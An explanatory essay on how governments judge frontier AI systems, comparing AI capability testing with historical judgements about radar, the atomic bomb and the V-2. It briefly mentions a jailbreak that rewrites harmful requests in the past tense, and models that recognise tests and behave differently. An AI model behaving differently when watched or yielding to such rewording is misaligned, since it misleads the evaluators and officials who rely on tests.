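# How governments judge frontier AI systems they cannot test or interpret for themselves

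## What a government needs in order to judge an AI system

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write an essay, translate a contract, produce working computer code and, with suitable software around it, carry out tasks on a computer on its own. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build and release the best-known models. Such companies are usually called *developers*. Governments take an interest because some of these abilities affect public safety. A model that is good at finding faults in software can help an engineer fix them or a criminal exploit them. Officials need to know what a model can do in order to decide whether to restrict it or leave it alone, and to judge whether a foreign rival has caught up.

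### Why testing comes after training

Frontier models have no equivalent of the drawings an inspector can use to start working out how much weight a bridge will bear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers make these models. Engineers do not write a model's instructions by hand. They set up a network of simple processing units connected by links of adjustable strength, called weights. They feed the network enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm changes the weights to improve the next attempt. This process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the finished model has billions or trillions of weights. The developer chooses the data and the training method but not each ability,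 and it cannot reliably tell from the weights what the model can do, so it has to try the model to find out.

A government judging a new AI system is in much the same position as a town council judging a newly trained locksmith. The council can get some idea of what she can open from her course certificates, but it has to test her on locks to find out.

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it usually does for customers. The quickest kind is a written exam. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, which Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen wrote for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes putting hundreds of questions to a model and scoring the answers automatically. AISI is a government body that tests frontier models and has no regulatory powers. Harder evaluations give the model a task and the tools to attempt it.

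A model can fail a test on tasks it could complete with better tools and more time. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through instructions, tools, time and computing budget. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists careful prompts and access to outside tools among the methods, and says that without elicitation, testers underestimate the model. Computing budget alone can change the result. In a 2025 experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, reproduced in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one model scored substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science when the testers let it compute for longer before answering.

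A model therefore has no single score, and how hard a tester should push it depends on whose misuse the tester is worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded companies' safety policies, quotes one policy that says testing effort should match the resources of the people who might misuse the model. The reviewers gave that part of the policy 75 per cent. They wanted to know what resources the company assumed those people had, and how much computing power it would spend on retraining the model for the test.

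*Safeguards* are the training and filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. If a model refuses all of a tester's requests, the tester learns how it responds to them but not whether it has the ability to carry them out. Safeguards can also fail. For example, researchers have got past them by rewriting a harmful request in the past tense.

*Pre-deployment access* is permission for an outside tester to use a model before its public release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Safety Institute (AISI's name until February 2025), says the purpose of government testing is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Testing before release matters most when a developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the model after that.

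Finally, a *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a rule or a company policy requires extra precautions. The council might decide that anyone who can open a bank-grade lock must register with the police. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated policies for managing the risks of more capable models, and many of these policies set thresholds of this kind. The version of OpenAI's policy that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises has two levels. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so the company must add safeguards and security controls. A model at "Critical" could open unprecedented routes to such harm, and the company must halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard.

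Some governments set their thresholds by the amount of computing power used to train a model, which is much easier to measure than the model's abilities. But developers can now also improve a model's performance by giving it more computing power when it is used, which these thresholds don't count.

### Two reasons for not knowing

Government examiners may be unable to tell whether an AI system could carry out a dangerous task in the real world because they lack something the developer has. Perhaps the government could not afford a realistic test environment, or the developer gave the examiners only brief access to the system and withheld its records. But examiners with a realistic test environment, full records and ample time with the system may still not know, because nobody, including the developer, has worked out how well success in a test predicts success in the real world.

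Governments that look at frontier AI run into both problems, and the remedies have little in common.

Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good commercial or security reasons. They also have internal models that are more capable than anything on sale. Outsiders cannot check a developer's work by repeating it, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

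Governments also lack skilled staff and computing power. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) compares the caps on US federal salaries, $195,200 for most staff and $250,600 at the very top, with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. It also reports that in 2025 the US military command for the Middle East acquired 28 advanced AI chips for classified work, and that the command's chief data officer thought no other part of the Defense Department had as much on classified networks. Commercial data centres that year held tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips. CAISI, the testing office in the US Commerce Department (the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), had 20 to 30 full-time staff and had received $30 million in total since 2024. Mahmood writes for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy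 group that wants Congress to spend more on these things, and he has chosen comparisons that make the gap look stark, but it would still be very wide after a generous correction.

A legislature knows how to address shortages of staff, computing power and information, even if it is reluctant to spend the money. It can raise salaries, buy chips and require developers to open their records.

In older safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet give assurances of that kind for AI, and often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Test results are also hard to interpret. Many models may have seen the test questions during training, in which case a high score reflects memory. A good score may also not predict how a model performs in use. In one experiment,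 researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

Failure is even harder to interpret. It shows only that the model failed those particular tasks, on that occasion, with the tools it had. Performance depends so heavily on the wording of the prompt and the choice of examples that testers find it difficult to show with confidence that a model *cannot* do something. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which testers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

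The best evidence that this second problem is real comes from the developers. In 2025 several of them released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out, through their own testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They could not settle the question even with complete access to the models, the best-paid staff in the industry and all the chips they wanted. A law can compel such a company to hand over its test results, but those results will be just as inconclusive for the government. Public money can pay for research into better tests, and that research may succeed, but funding cannot guarantee when.

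*FUSE* (2026), a paper that proposes a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, points out that governance proposals assume comparable third-party measurements exist. Existing measurements tend to come from a single vendor, cover a single ability or be hard to combine into one profile. *FUSE* is promoting its own remedy, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has no framework to promote, also describes a patchwork of benchmarks without an agreed classification of capabilities.

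A government that confuses the two problems may buy chips to answer a question that chips cannot help answer, or it may accept that "nobody knows" something the developer knows but has not disclosed.

### What officials use instead

Officials have to make decisions before the science is settled, so when they cannot judge a technology directly, they rely on something they can judge. The four common substitutes are an analogy with a known technology, the opinion of trusted experts, a demonstration, and the developer's assurances.

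A council that judges by analogy assumes that the new locksmith is like the previous one, so its judgment carries over the limits of the old case. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) observes that people expect the future to resemble the past, and that deeply embedded assumptions are the hardest to catch because they do not feel like assumptions. Its main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. American export controls had cut China's access to the most advanced chips, and observers in Washington assumed that competitive AI needed those chips because better hardware had driven progress for so long. But DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that closely fitted the hardware they could get.

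The same episode shows how relying on experts can go wrong. R1 shocked the American policy community but not most AI researchers, who could follow Chinese progress in published papers. The right experts existed, but officials were not talking to them often enough. Picking the right expert is hard because it takes some of the knowledge the official lacks, and a distinguished expert may have no experience with the technology in question. Experts also like to show their expertise, as Langan Riekhof and Lin remark, so they may be reluctant to say "I don't know".

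A demonstration shows an official only one event, under conditions that somebody arranged, though it feels like the most solid of the four because he sees it happen. The locksmith may have chosen the lock, or she may have had a bad morning. Many celebrated breakthroughs fail independent testing, as did cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion could work under ordinary conditions. Long acquaintance does not fully protect against error either. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, software developers believed that AI was making them more productive when it was slowing experienced programmers down by 19 per cent on complex tasks. The tools have improved since then, but people who used them for a living had misjudged even the direction of the effect.

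The remaining option is to rely on the developer, which knows the most about the system but also has the most at stake. A company racing to release a model has reason to play down its dangers, while one seeking investors or military contracts has reason to exaggerate its power, so officials cannot correct for bias in the same way every time. An honest developer may also be wrong, for the reasons above. There is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before the model is released.

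Officials usually rely on several opinions at once and are reassured when they agree. They should ask where each opinion came from. If an expert formed his view at the developer's demonstration, his agreement with the developer is not independent confirmation.

### Missed capabilities and false alarms

Officials can misjudge a technology in two ways. A *missed capability* means they judged it weaker or less feasible than it is, and a *false alarm* means they judged it more dangerous or more advanced than it is.

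| | The model can do it | The model cannot do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials conclude that it can** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **Officials conclude that it cannot** | Missed capability | Correct reassurance |

With a given test, reducing false alarms tends to increase misses, and vice versa. Suppose the council marks its lock test out of 100. Locksmiths who could open the vault score from 50 to 90, and those who could not score from 20 to 60. If the council raises the alarm at 50, it misses nobody but puts some harmless locksmiths on the police register. If it waits for a mark above 60, it raises no false alarms but gives a clean certificate to some locksmiths who could open the vault. To reduce both mistakes, the council needs a test on which the two groups' scores overlap less. Good elicitation helps because it should raise the marks of those who have the skill and do little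 for those who lack it.

Military planners have a long acquaintance with missed capabilities, which they discuss under the name of technology surprise. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of US Army research, uses four types that originate with the Defense Intelligence Agency:

- a major breakthrough in science or engineering, such as stealth aircraft;
- the revelation of secret progress, such as Britain's breaking of the German Enigma cipher;
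- progress that is faster than anyone expected, such as the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, which by Langan Riekhof and Lin's account came at least five years ahead of intelligence estimates;
- a new use for available equipment, such as the German tank divisions that broke through in France in 1940.

All four are missed capabilities. The list omits the opposite error, believing in a weapon that does not exist, which can surprise a government just as badly. In 2002 American intelligence assessed that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but after the invasion US forces found no evidence of them.

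A government judging an AI system has to weigh the risk of wrongly restricting it against the risk of missing a dangerous capability. The National Academies hold that a missed innovation is likelier to harm national security than a failed one. That is sensible advice for an army deciding what research to fund, which may lose some money on a failed project, but it applies less easily to a government that may ban a product or start a war. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and officials who wait for proof may leave the public exposed. Officials will also hear quickly from a developer whose product they have wrongly restricted, but not from the future victims of a missed capability, who do not yet know they will be harmed.

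### Five questions for every case

A torpedo and a language model have little in common as machines. The officials who had to judge them can still be compared, on five questions:

1. What was the claim?
2. Who was able to test it?
3. What did officials compare it with?
4. What did they decide?
5. What turned out to be true?

The order matters because knowing the fifth answer tends to bias the other four. How a decision turned out does not prove whether it was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. For some of the AI cases of 2026, the fifth answer is not yet known.

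Famous cases are also a biased sample. Scholars and intelligence agencies hold post-mortems on surprises, and the events that Langan Riekhof and Lin draw on, among them Pearl Harbor, the Tet Offensive and the attacks of September 11th, are famous because somebody failed to foresee them. Few people write the history of a weapon that officials assessed correctly and dealt with in time. Ten well-known cases can therefore show how governments get such judgements wrong, but not how often. A feature that appears in every failure also may not be the cause. Ignored warnings appear in many of these cases, but nobody has counted the warnings that officials rightly ignored in other years about things that never happened.

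## Radar and the atomic bomb: unfamiliar weapons judged by calculation

In 1934 Britain had no reliable way to detect bombers before they arrived. In an air defence exercise that year, well over half of the mock raiders sent against London reached their targets unopposed, even though the defenders knew their routes in advance, according to Purbeck Radar, a museum trust. The Army was experimenting with huge concrete mirrors that focused engine noise onto microphones. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* recounts that the largest design could detect an aircraft 30 to 40 kilometres away, giving about four minutes' warning of a fast bomber. When Air Marshal Hugh Dowding went to Romney Marsh to watch a test, a passing milk cart ruined it.

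A. P. Rowe, an Air Ministry official, was so concerned that he gathered the ministry's files on air defence. He warned his superior, H. E. Wimperis, the director of scientific research, that Britain would lose a major war unless somebody found a new method of defence. Wimperis took the matter to the Secretary of State in November 1934 and secured a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard. The Tizard Committee, which included the Nobel-winning physiologist A. V. Hill and the physicist Patrick Blackett, first met on 28 January 1935.

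For years, inventors had been offering the ministry a "death ray" that would kill or disable at a distance. *The "Death Ray"*, a 1924 newspaper report, carried the ministry's account of a demonstration in which one of them, Harry Grindell Matthews, lit an electric lamp and stopped a small motorcycle engine from about 15 yards away. The ministry also had a standing offer of £1,000 for anyone who could kill a sheep with a ray at 100 yards, but nobody won the money.

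The £1,000 prize was a cheap way to deal with inventors, but it could show only whether someone who wanted the money had a working ray. *Tracking radar* (Bushell, 2019) describes reports from Germany by the mid-1930s suggesting that scientists there had built a weapon using high-powered radio waves. The prize could not test those reports, because a German military laboratory would not enter a British competition.

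Wimperis had already asked Hill about death rays over lunch in October 1934. According to Van der Kloot's *AV Hill and the Death Ray*, Hill advised him to have radio specialists calculate how much power one would need. That was a much better question, because the answer would apply to any radio death ray, including one the British had never seen.

### The death-ray calculation

The question went to Robert Watson-Watt, superintendent of the Radio Research Station near Slough, who passed it to his assistant Arnold Wilkins. According to Purbeck Radar's *Arnold Wilkins*, Watson-Watt left him a note asking how much radio power it would take to heat eight pints of water from 98°F to 105°F at a distance of 5 km and a height of 1 km. Wilkins guessed that the water represented an airman's blood and the higher temperature a fever.

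Eight imperial pints of water weigh about 4.5 kg, and warming them by 7°F (3.9°C) takes about 74,000 joules. To get from energy to transmitter power, one also needs an exposure time, an absorbing area and a beam. The note as Purbeck Radar describes it has none of these, but Watson-Watt's memorandum to the Air Ministry supplies them: ten minutes, one square metre, and an antenna with a gain of 22 decibels, which makes the beam about 160 times as strong as if the transmitter radiated equally in all directions. The required power is then

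**P = 4πr²E ÷ (A × t × G)**

where *r* is the distance to the target, *E* the energy it must absorb, *A* its absorbing area, *t* the exposure time and *G* the gain of the antenna. The target has to absorb 74,000 joules in 600 seconds, or about 123 watts. Without a beam, the transmitter would have to put 123 watts on every square metre of a sphere 5.1 km in radius, which comes to 40 billion watts. The beam cuts this to about 250 million watts. The BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry, in Northamptonshire, radiated 10,000.

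For the memorandum, Watson-Watt replaced the blood with a whole man, represented by 75 kg of water, and brought him much closer.

| | The eight-pints question | Watson-Watt's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Water to be heated | 4.5 kg | 75 kg |
| Rise in temperature | 3.9°C | 2°C |
| Distance | 5.1 km | 600 m |
| Power absorbed over ten minutes | 123 W | 1,050 W |
| Transmitter power without a beam | 40 GW | 4.7 GW |
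| Transmitter power with a beam | 250 MW | 30 MW |

Even 30 megawatts, far more than any transmitter of the time could produce, would have warmed the airman only about as fast as direct midday sunshine. The assumptions heavily favoured the weapon. The airman was assumed to absorb all the energy that reached him, lose no heat, and stay within 600 metres for ten minutes, though a bomber flying at 200 km/h would cover 33 km in that time. A metal aircraft would also have shielded him. The weapon needed thousands of times the available power even under these assumptions, so the conclusion did not depend on the exact figures.

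### Why detection looked feasible

Wilkins rejected the ray, but he also remembered that Post Office engineers had noticed aircraft disturbing their radio reception, and he suggested that reflected radio waves might reveal a bomber. Watson-Watt told the ministry that detecting aircraft by radio was a "less unpromising" problem, and the committee asked for numbers.

Austin (1999), in *Precursors to Radar*, reconstructs the calculation. The metal wings of a night bomber were about 25 metres across, so they should behave like an aerial tuned to waves 50 metres long. Wilkins assumed the bomber was 6 km up and 6 km away along the ground, or 8.5 km in a straight line. Each ampere of current in the transmitting aerial would then produce a field of about 14 millivolts per metre at the bomber, which would drive a current of 1.5 milliamperes in its wings. The wings would re-radiate, returning a field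 of about 15 microvolts per metre to the ground. Broadcasting stations used about 15 amperes, so after a generous allowance for losses Watson-Watt expected roughly a tenth of a millivolt per metre, which ordinary receivers could pick up.

A field of that strength carries less than 30 trillionths of a watt per square metre. The death ray in the memorandum had to deliver about 1,000 watts per square metre, some 40 trillion times as much. Watson-Watt worried that the detection figures might be out by a factor of ten, but the margin was large enough for the idea to remain workable even if they were.

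The detection estimate generously assumed that the wings were exactly the right length, lay parallel to the incoming wave and wasted no energy. Such assumptions would have strengthened a finding that detection was impossible, but they weakened the finding that it would work, so Dowding was right to want a demonstration before he backed the project.

The demonstration took place on 26 February 1935. A Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the beam from Daventry while Watson-Watt, Wilkins and Rowe watched a cathode-ray tube about 10 km from the transmitter. Wilkins and Watson-Watt had connected two aerials so that the signal arriving directly from the station cancelled out. A wave reflected from the aircraft would arrive at a different angle, so it would not cancel out and would move the trace on the screen. Radar Pages reports that the trace moved on three occasions, for about four minutes,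 as the bomber passed. According to Purbeck Radar, they detected the bomber up to 8 miles away, and Dowding then released £10,000 for further work. Austin says Dowding provided the money before the flight.

Grindell Matthews and Watson-Watt both gave officials a demonstration, but Watson-Watt's was much better evidence. Matthews showed an effect on a small engine at 15 yards, and an ordinary spreading beam would be more than 100,000 times weaker at 5 km than at 15 yards. Watson-Watt used a real bomber at a useful distance to test a prediction already written down. The trial needed only a borrowed aircraft, a van of equipment and a transmitter that the BBC had built for something else. It showed that a bomber returned a detectable echo, but not that radio could measure the bomber's position.

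The ministry then stopped building the sound-mirror system in 1935, and by July that year the radio team on the Suffolk coast was detecting aircraft at 40 miles. Chain Home, a network of 20 stations, began operating on Good Friday 1939 and guided British fighters in the Battle of Britain the following year.

### A bomb from a pound of uranium

In early 1940 Otto Frisch, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, asked his fellow refugee Rudolf Peierls what would happen if someone had a large piece of pure uranium-235, a rare form that makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 atom, the atom releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms in a chain reaction. In a small piece, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The smallest amount that can sustain the reaction is the *critical mass*. The American Nuclear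 Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* explains that Peierls had published the theory in 1939 but had not put numbers into it.

Frisch and Peierls (1940) calculated the critical radius in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. They assumed that each splitting released 2.3 neutrons and that a neutron would travel 2.6 cm through the metal before splitting another atom. The critical radius was 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.

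Frisch and Peierls also explained why others had thought a bomb impossible. Most researchers had been trying to slow the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium-235. But a reaction with slow neutrons takes at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow appreciably. By then the uranium has burst its container and expanded, which stops the reaction at roughly the strength of an ordinary explosive. With fast neutrons in pure uranium-235, the equivalent time is about four billionths of a second. They estimated that a 5 kg bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite.

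In a companion paper for non-specialists, Frisch and Peierls wrote that the critical size was the only uncertainty, and that it could be settled by separating a small amount of uranium-235 and measuring it. They were still "fairly confident" that the critical mass was about a pound, but the modern value for a bare sphere is about 50 kg. The error was large because the critical radius is proportional to the distance a neutron travels, and the mass grows with the cube of the radius. If the true distance is twice the assumed one, the critical mass is eight times as large. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), a physicist's reassessment, calls the estimate "far too low" but the analysis "fundamentally sound".

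The British government referred the idea to a group of scientists code-named the MAUD Committee. In July, the MAUD Committee (1941) reported that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now thought that a bomb with 25 lb (11 kg) of uranium-235 would have the destructive effect of 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant producing about a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost roughly £5 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

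The physicists relied partly on outside experts and existing evidence. Imperial Chemical Industries supplied the date after consulting an engineer at Metropolitan-Vickers, a maker of heavy electrical machinery. A specialist at Woolwich, the government arsenal, estimated how long it would take to work out a way to fire the two halves of the bomb together. The committee used the 1917 explosion of a ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia, as a guide to the damage. The ship was carrying more than 2,300 tons of explosives, and the blast flattened almost everything within three-quarters of a mile. The committee assumed that the plant would use only the kinds of fine metal gauze that manufacturers could already make.

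But the bomb could not have a trial like Daventry, because less than a critical mass does nothing. Nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, and even the smallest bomb would take a great deal of time and money. The committee was convinced of the principle. It admitted that the critical size was uncertain, but thought it most unlikely that the error was large enough to change the conclusion. It also noted that the largest spending could wait until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the separation plant. At the end of August Lord Cherwell, the scientific adviser who later doubted that Germany had a long-range rocket, took the matter to Winston Churchill, and the government went ahead.

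### The same physics in Washington

The American government had started earlier. In October 1939 Albert Einstein and two allies persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a Committee on Uranium, according to OSTI's *S1 Committee*, a history from the US Energy Department. Lyman Briggs, a physicist who ran the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it, and the Army and Navy each had a representative on it.

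Briggs's committee spent much of its effort on a different question, whether slow neutrons could sustain a chain reaction in graphite and ordinary uranium. Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, records that in June 1940 nearly all American work on the chain reaction was at Columbia University, where Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were attempting this. Success could have led to a source of power, but it would not have shown that a fast-neutron bomb was possible. In May 1941, Compton's review for the National Academy of Sciences, *Report of the Uranium Committee*, listed bombs third among the military uses, after scattering radioactive material from aircraft and powering ships.

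The British sent their report to Washington and heard nothing for weeks. Marcus Oliphant, the physicist who had brought Peierls to Birmingham, flew over to find out why. According to the Nuclear Museum, he found that Briggs had locked the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant went to Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist in California, who helped him get his message to Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research.

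The safe cannot explain the whole delay. OSTI's *The MAUD Report* says that Bush had received a draft through his own London office in July, only days after reading an American review that disappointed him. American scientists had been in touch with the MAUD Committee since the autumn of 1940. Washington already had the information, so Oliphant seems to have supplied the urgency and Bush the authority to act. By the end of 1941 Bush had concluded that the chance of a bomb in time for the war justified an all-out effort, and that Briggs's section, in Smyth's words, "was not properly organized" for one. He moved the work into a new organisation, where a small group that included the vice-president and the Secretary of War set policy.

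### The bombs of 1945

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 contained about 64 kg of enriched uranium and exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT. The MAUD Committee had underestimated the uranium nearly sixfold and the yield about eightfold, and the bomb came more than a year and a half later than it had hoped. Its largest error was in the cost. The American project spent about $2 billion, roughly a hundred times the £5 million estimate at the exchange rate of the day, although that money paid for several plants and for a second kind of bomb that used plutonium. The committee was right that a single aircraft could carry a bomb that would wreck a city, which was the question that mattered most to ministers in 1941.

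Some senior people still did not believe in 1945 that the bomb would work. Digital History's *Decision Making* reports that Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief military adviser, told him, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy knew about chemical explosives, which explode in small quantities as well as large ones and which a navy can test in small amounts. The MAUD Committee had pointed out four years earlier that a uranium explosion works by a very different mechanism. Leahy's expertise made him confident about a question it did not cover. Frisch and Peierls had suggested consulting an expert on high explosives, but on the separate question of how materials would behave in the blast.

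Leahy's opinion did little harm, because the project did not depend on it. On 16 July the Army had tested the plutonium bomb in New Mexico. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, reported that about 13½ pounds of plutonium had produced an explosion beyond anyone's most optimistic expectations. Wellerstein prints his message in *The Most Awful Responsibility*.

### Known physics and luck

Both stories can be told with much less credit to the officials. In 1904 a German engineer built a crude radio device for preventing collisions in fog, and according to the encyclopedia article *History of radar*, eight countries independently developed true radar between 1934 and 1939. Watson-Watt's own station was already bouncing radio pulses off the upper atmosphere and timing them on a cathode-ray tube. Watson-Watt concedes in *British Radar in WW2* that people knew both the need and the elements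 of the solution before 1935. On this view, Britain would have had radar anyway, and the death-ray inquiry led to it by luck.

That explains well why radar existed, but not why Britain had a working chain of stations five months before the war. US Navy researchers had also found that they could detect ships by radio echoes, but the American Physical Society's *Sir Robert Watson-Watt* says their invention was largely ignored. The Linda Hall Library's *Robert Watson-Watt* says his proposal for radar was not the first, but was the first that anyone with authority listened to. Wimperis could reach a minister, and Dowding could find the money. Britain was also lucky that the question reached Wilkins, who had heard about the Post Office's interference, but a ministry can make such luck more likely by consulting people who feel free to answer a question it did not ask.

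London and Washington responded differently to the prospect of an atomic bomb, although both had the same physics. Access to leaders doesn't explain the difference either, since Roosevelt himself had created Briggs's committee. The MAUD Committee had a narrower question and answered it with estimates of weight, cost and timing, which gave ministers something specific to decide on. But Britain was also at war throughout, while the United States did not enter the war until December 1941. With only two governments to compare, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to the committees and how much to the bombing of London.

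Luck may have mattered most at the start. Frisch and Peierls thought that 100,000 separation tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, so the critical mass they had calculated would take six days to make. The true critical mass, about 50 kg, would have taken well over a year, and the proposal would have looked far less urgent. By July 1941 the MAUD Committee was planning on a bomb with eleven times as much uranium as Frisch and Peierls had suggested, and it still recommended going ahead.

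## The V-2 rocket: experts who assumed the wrong fuel

In 1943 British officials again had to judge an unfamiliar weapon by calculation, this time the German rocket later known as the V-2. They first had to piece together its design from spies, prisoners and aerial photographs. They correctly concluded that the rocket existed, but most of their specialists assumed the wrong kind of fuel, and for more than a year that mistake distorted their estimates of its weight and the damage it could do.

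The first warning had come in 1939. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of a British official history, an anonymous correspondent wrote to the naval attaché in Oslo soon after war broke out and offered a report on German technical work. The British accepted by changing the opening words of a German-language news broadcast on a certain evening, as the correspondent had asked, and the Oslo Report arrived in early November. It described two kinds of radar, remotely controlled glider bombs, stabilised rockets and an experimental station at Peenemünde, off the Baltic coast.

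The report covered so much that some officials suspected a hoax, because they doubted one man could know it all unless someone had briefed him. Parts of it later proved accurate. In 1942 a British raiding party in Normandy dismantled one of the radar sets it described and brought pieces home, and the following year Germany attacked British ships with a glider bomb of the kind it described. But British intelligence heard almost nothing more about the rockets for three years and had more urgent things to look for.

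Late in 1942 an agent began reporting rocket trials on the Baltic. On 22 March 1943, hidden microphones picked up a conversation between two German generals captured in North Africa. *Preemptive Defense*, a US Air Force history (Gruen, 1998), recounts that one of the generals described rocket tests he had seen near Berlin and doubted that the work had progressed much since. They did not know that anyone was listening, so it was hard to argue that they were planting a story.

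On 11 April the War Office circulated a paper on the rocket after consulting two scientists, including Alwyn Crow, the head of British rocket development. It described a weapon 95 feet long that weighed 9.5 tons, carried a 1.25-ton warhead and took off from a "projector", a launcher about 100 yards long. The weights were nearly right, but largely by luck. The real rocket was half as long, and the figures seem to have been based on an unstated assumption that it burned solid fuel.

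The Chiefs of Staff wanted one person to take charge, and the job went to Duncan Sandys, a junior minister and Churchill's son-in-law. He thought it more urgent to establish that the rocket existed and to prepare for it than to work out its exact design. His first report, on 14 May, tentatively suggested a 70-ton rocket with a warhead of up to 10 tons.

### The meeting of 29 June

In June, photographs of Peenemünde showed objects about 38 feet long and 7 feet across. R. V. Jones, the physicist responsible for scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, finished an interim report on the 26th. In his summary, reprinted in German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons* (1943), he concluded from agents, prisoners and photographs that the rocket was real "beyond doubt of 'planting'", and put its weight at 40 to 80 tons. Jones thought the Germans were still having trouble controlling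 it in flight and were probably making only a few. The only immediate countermeasure he could see was to bomb Peenemünde.

The Cabinet's Defence Committee met three days later. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, argued that the rocket was a hoax. He doubted that the Germans would spend so much effort on such an unwieldy weapon, and pointed out that they had left the supposed rockets in the open without camouflage. He suspected a cover story for something else, possibly a pilotless aircraft. Sandys replied that it would be absurd to stage a hoax likely to bring a heavy air raid down on a valuable research station. When Churchill asked Jones for his view, Jones said that Peenemünde was one of Germany's two most important experimental establishments. He considered the evidence for the rocket rather stronger than his evidence in 1940 for the radio beams that guided German bombers,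 and he had been right about the beams.

The committee decided to bomb Peenemünde and asked Sandys and Jones to look into pilotless aircraft as well. Neither decision depended on the rocket's weight. The station was worth attacking whether the rocket weighed 12 tons or 70, and even if there was no rocket.

On the night of 17 August the RAF sent 597 bombers, of which 40 did not return. The raid killed 735 people, including some senior technicians, and the Germans moved production into an underground factory. *Lost In Space*, Hunt's article in an RAF journal, reports that Bomber Command thought it had delayed the programme by four to six months. Walter Dornberger, the general who ran the programme, thought the delay was four to six weeks.

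### How the fuel determined the weight

British rockets burned cordite, a solid propellant also used in guns. A solid-fuel rocket burns its fuel in the tube that stores it, so the whole tube has to withstand hot gas at high pressure. That takes strong steel, which is heavy. Crow's 1947 lecture, *The Rocket as a Weapon of War in the British Forces*, explained that a fast rocket needs a lot of propellant relative to its total weight. His engineers had struggled to achieve this because their tubes had to be thicker and heavier than they wanted.

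The reason is a standard formula. If one ignores gravity and air resistance, the speed a rocket gains is

**v = u × ln(m₀ ÷ m₁)**

where *u* is the speed of its exhaust, *m₀* its weight when full and *m₁* its weight when empty. The V-2's exhaust left at about 7,000 feet per second, and it carried about 9 tons of fuel in a total of 12.5. The formula gives a speed of about 8,900 feet per second. A rocket with the same exhaust that was only half fuel would gain about 4,900. The V-2 reached about 5,000 in practice, after gravity and the air had slowed it, so the half-fuel rocket would have fallen well short.

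A designer who must use heavy tubes can compensate for their weight by building the rocket in stages and dropping each one when it is empty, or by firing the rocket from a mortar to give it initial speed. British specialists expected the Germans to do one or the other.

Their large weight estimate is also easy to reconstruct from the photographs. A cylinder 38 feet long and 7 feet across holds about 1,460 cubic feet. Cordite weighs roughly 100 pounds per cubic foot, so a full cylinder would weigh 65 tons. A pointed nose would reduce that, and a thick steel tube would increase it.

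Liquid fuel changes almost every number in this sum. The V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, which it carried in separate tanks. A steam turbine drove pumps that forced both liquids into a combustion chamber about 3 feet across at the back of the rocket. Only the chamber and the pumping system had to withstand high pressure, so the rest could be light. *The Mechanism of the German Rocket Bomb ("V2")* (Perring, 1945) reports what the British found when they examined the rocket. The steel skin was about a fortieth of an inch thick. The two tanks held about 150 cubic feet each, or 300 cubic feet of fuel in total. A specialist thinking of cordite might have assumed well over 1,000. The liquids were also only about two-thirds as dense as cordite.

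The V-2 also needed no projector. It could stand on its tail on a small platform and take off by itself, because four graphite vanes in its exhaust steered it from the moment the engine reached full power.

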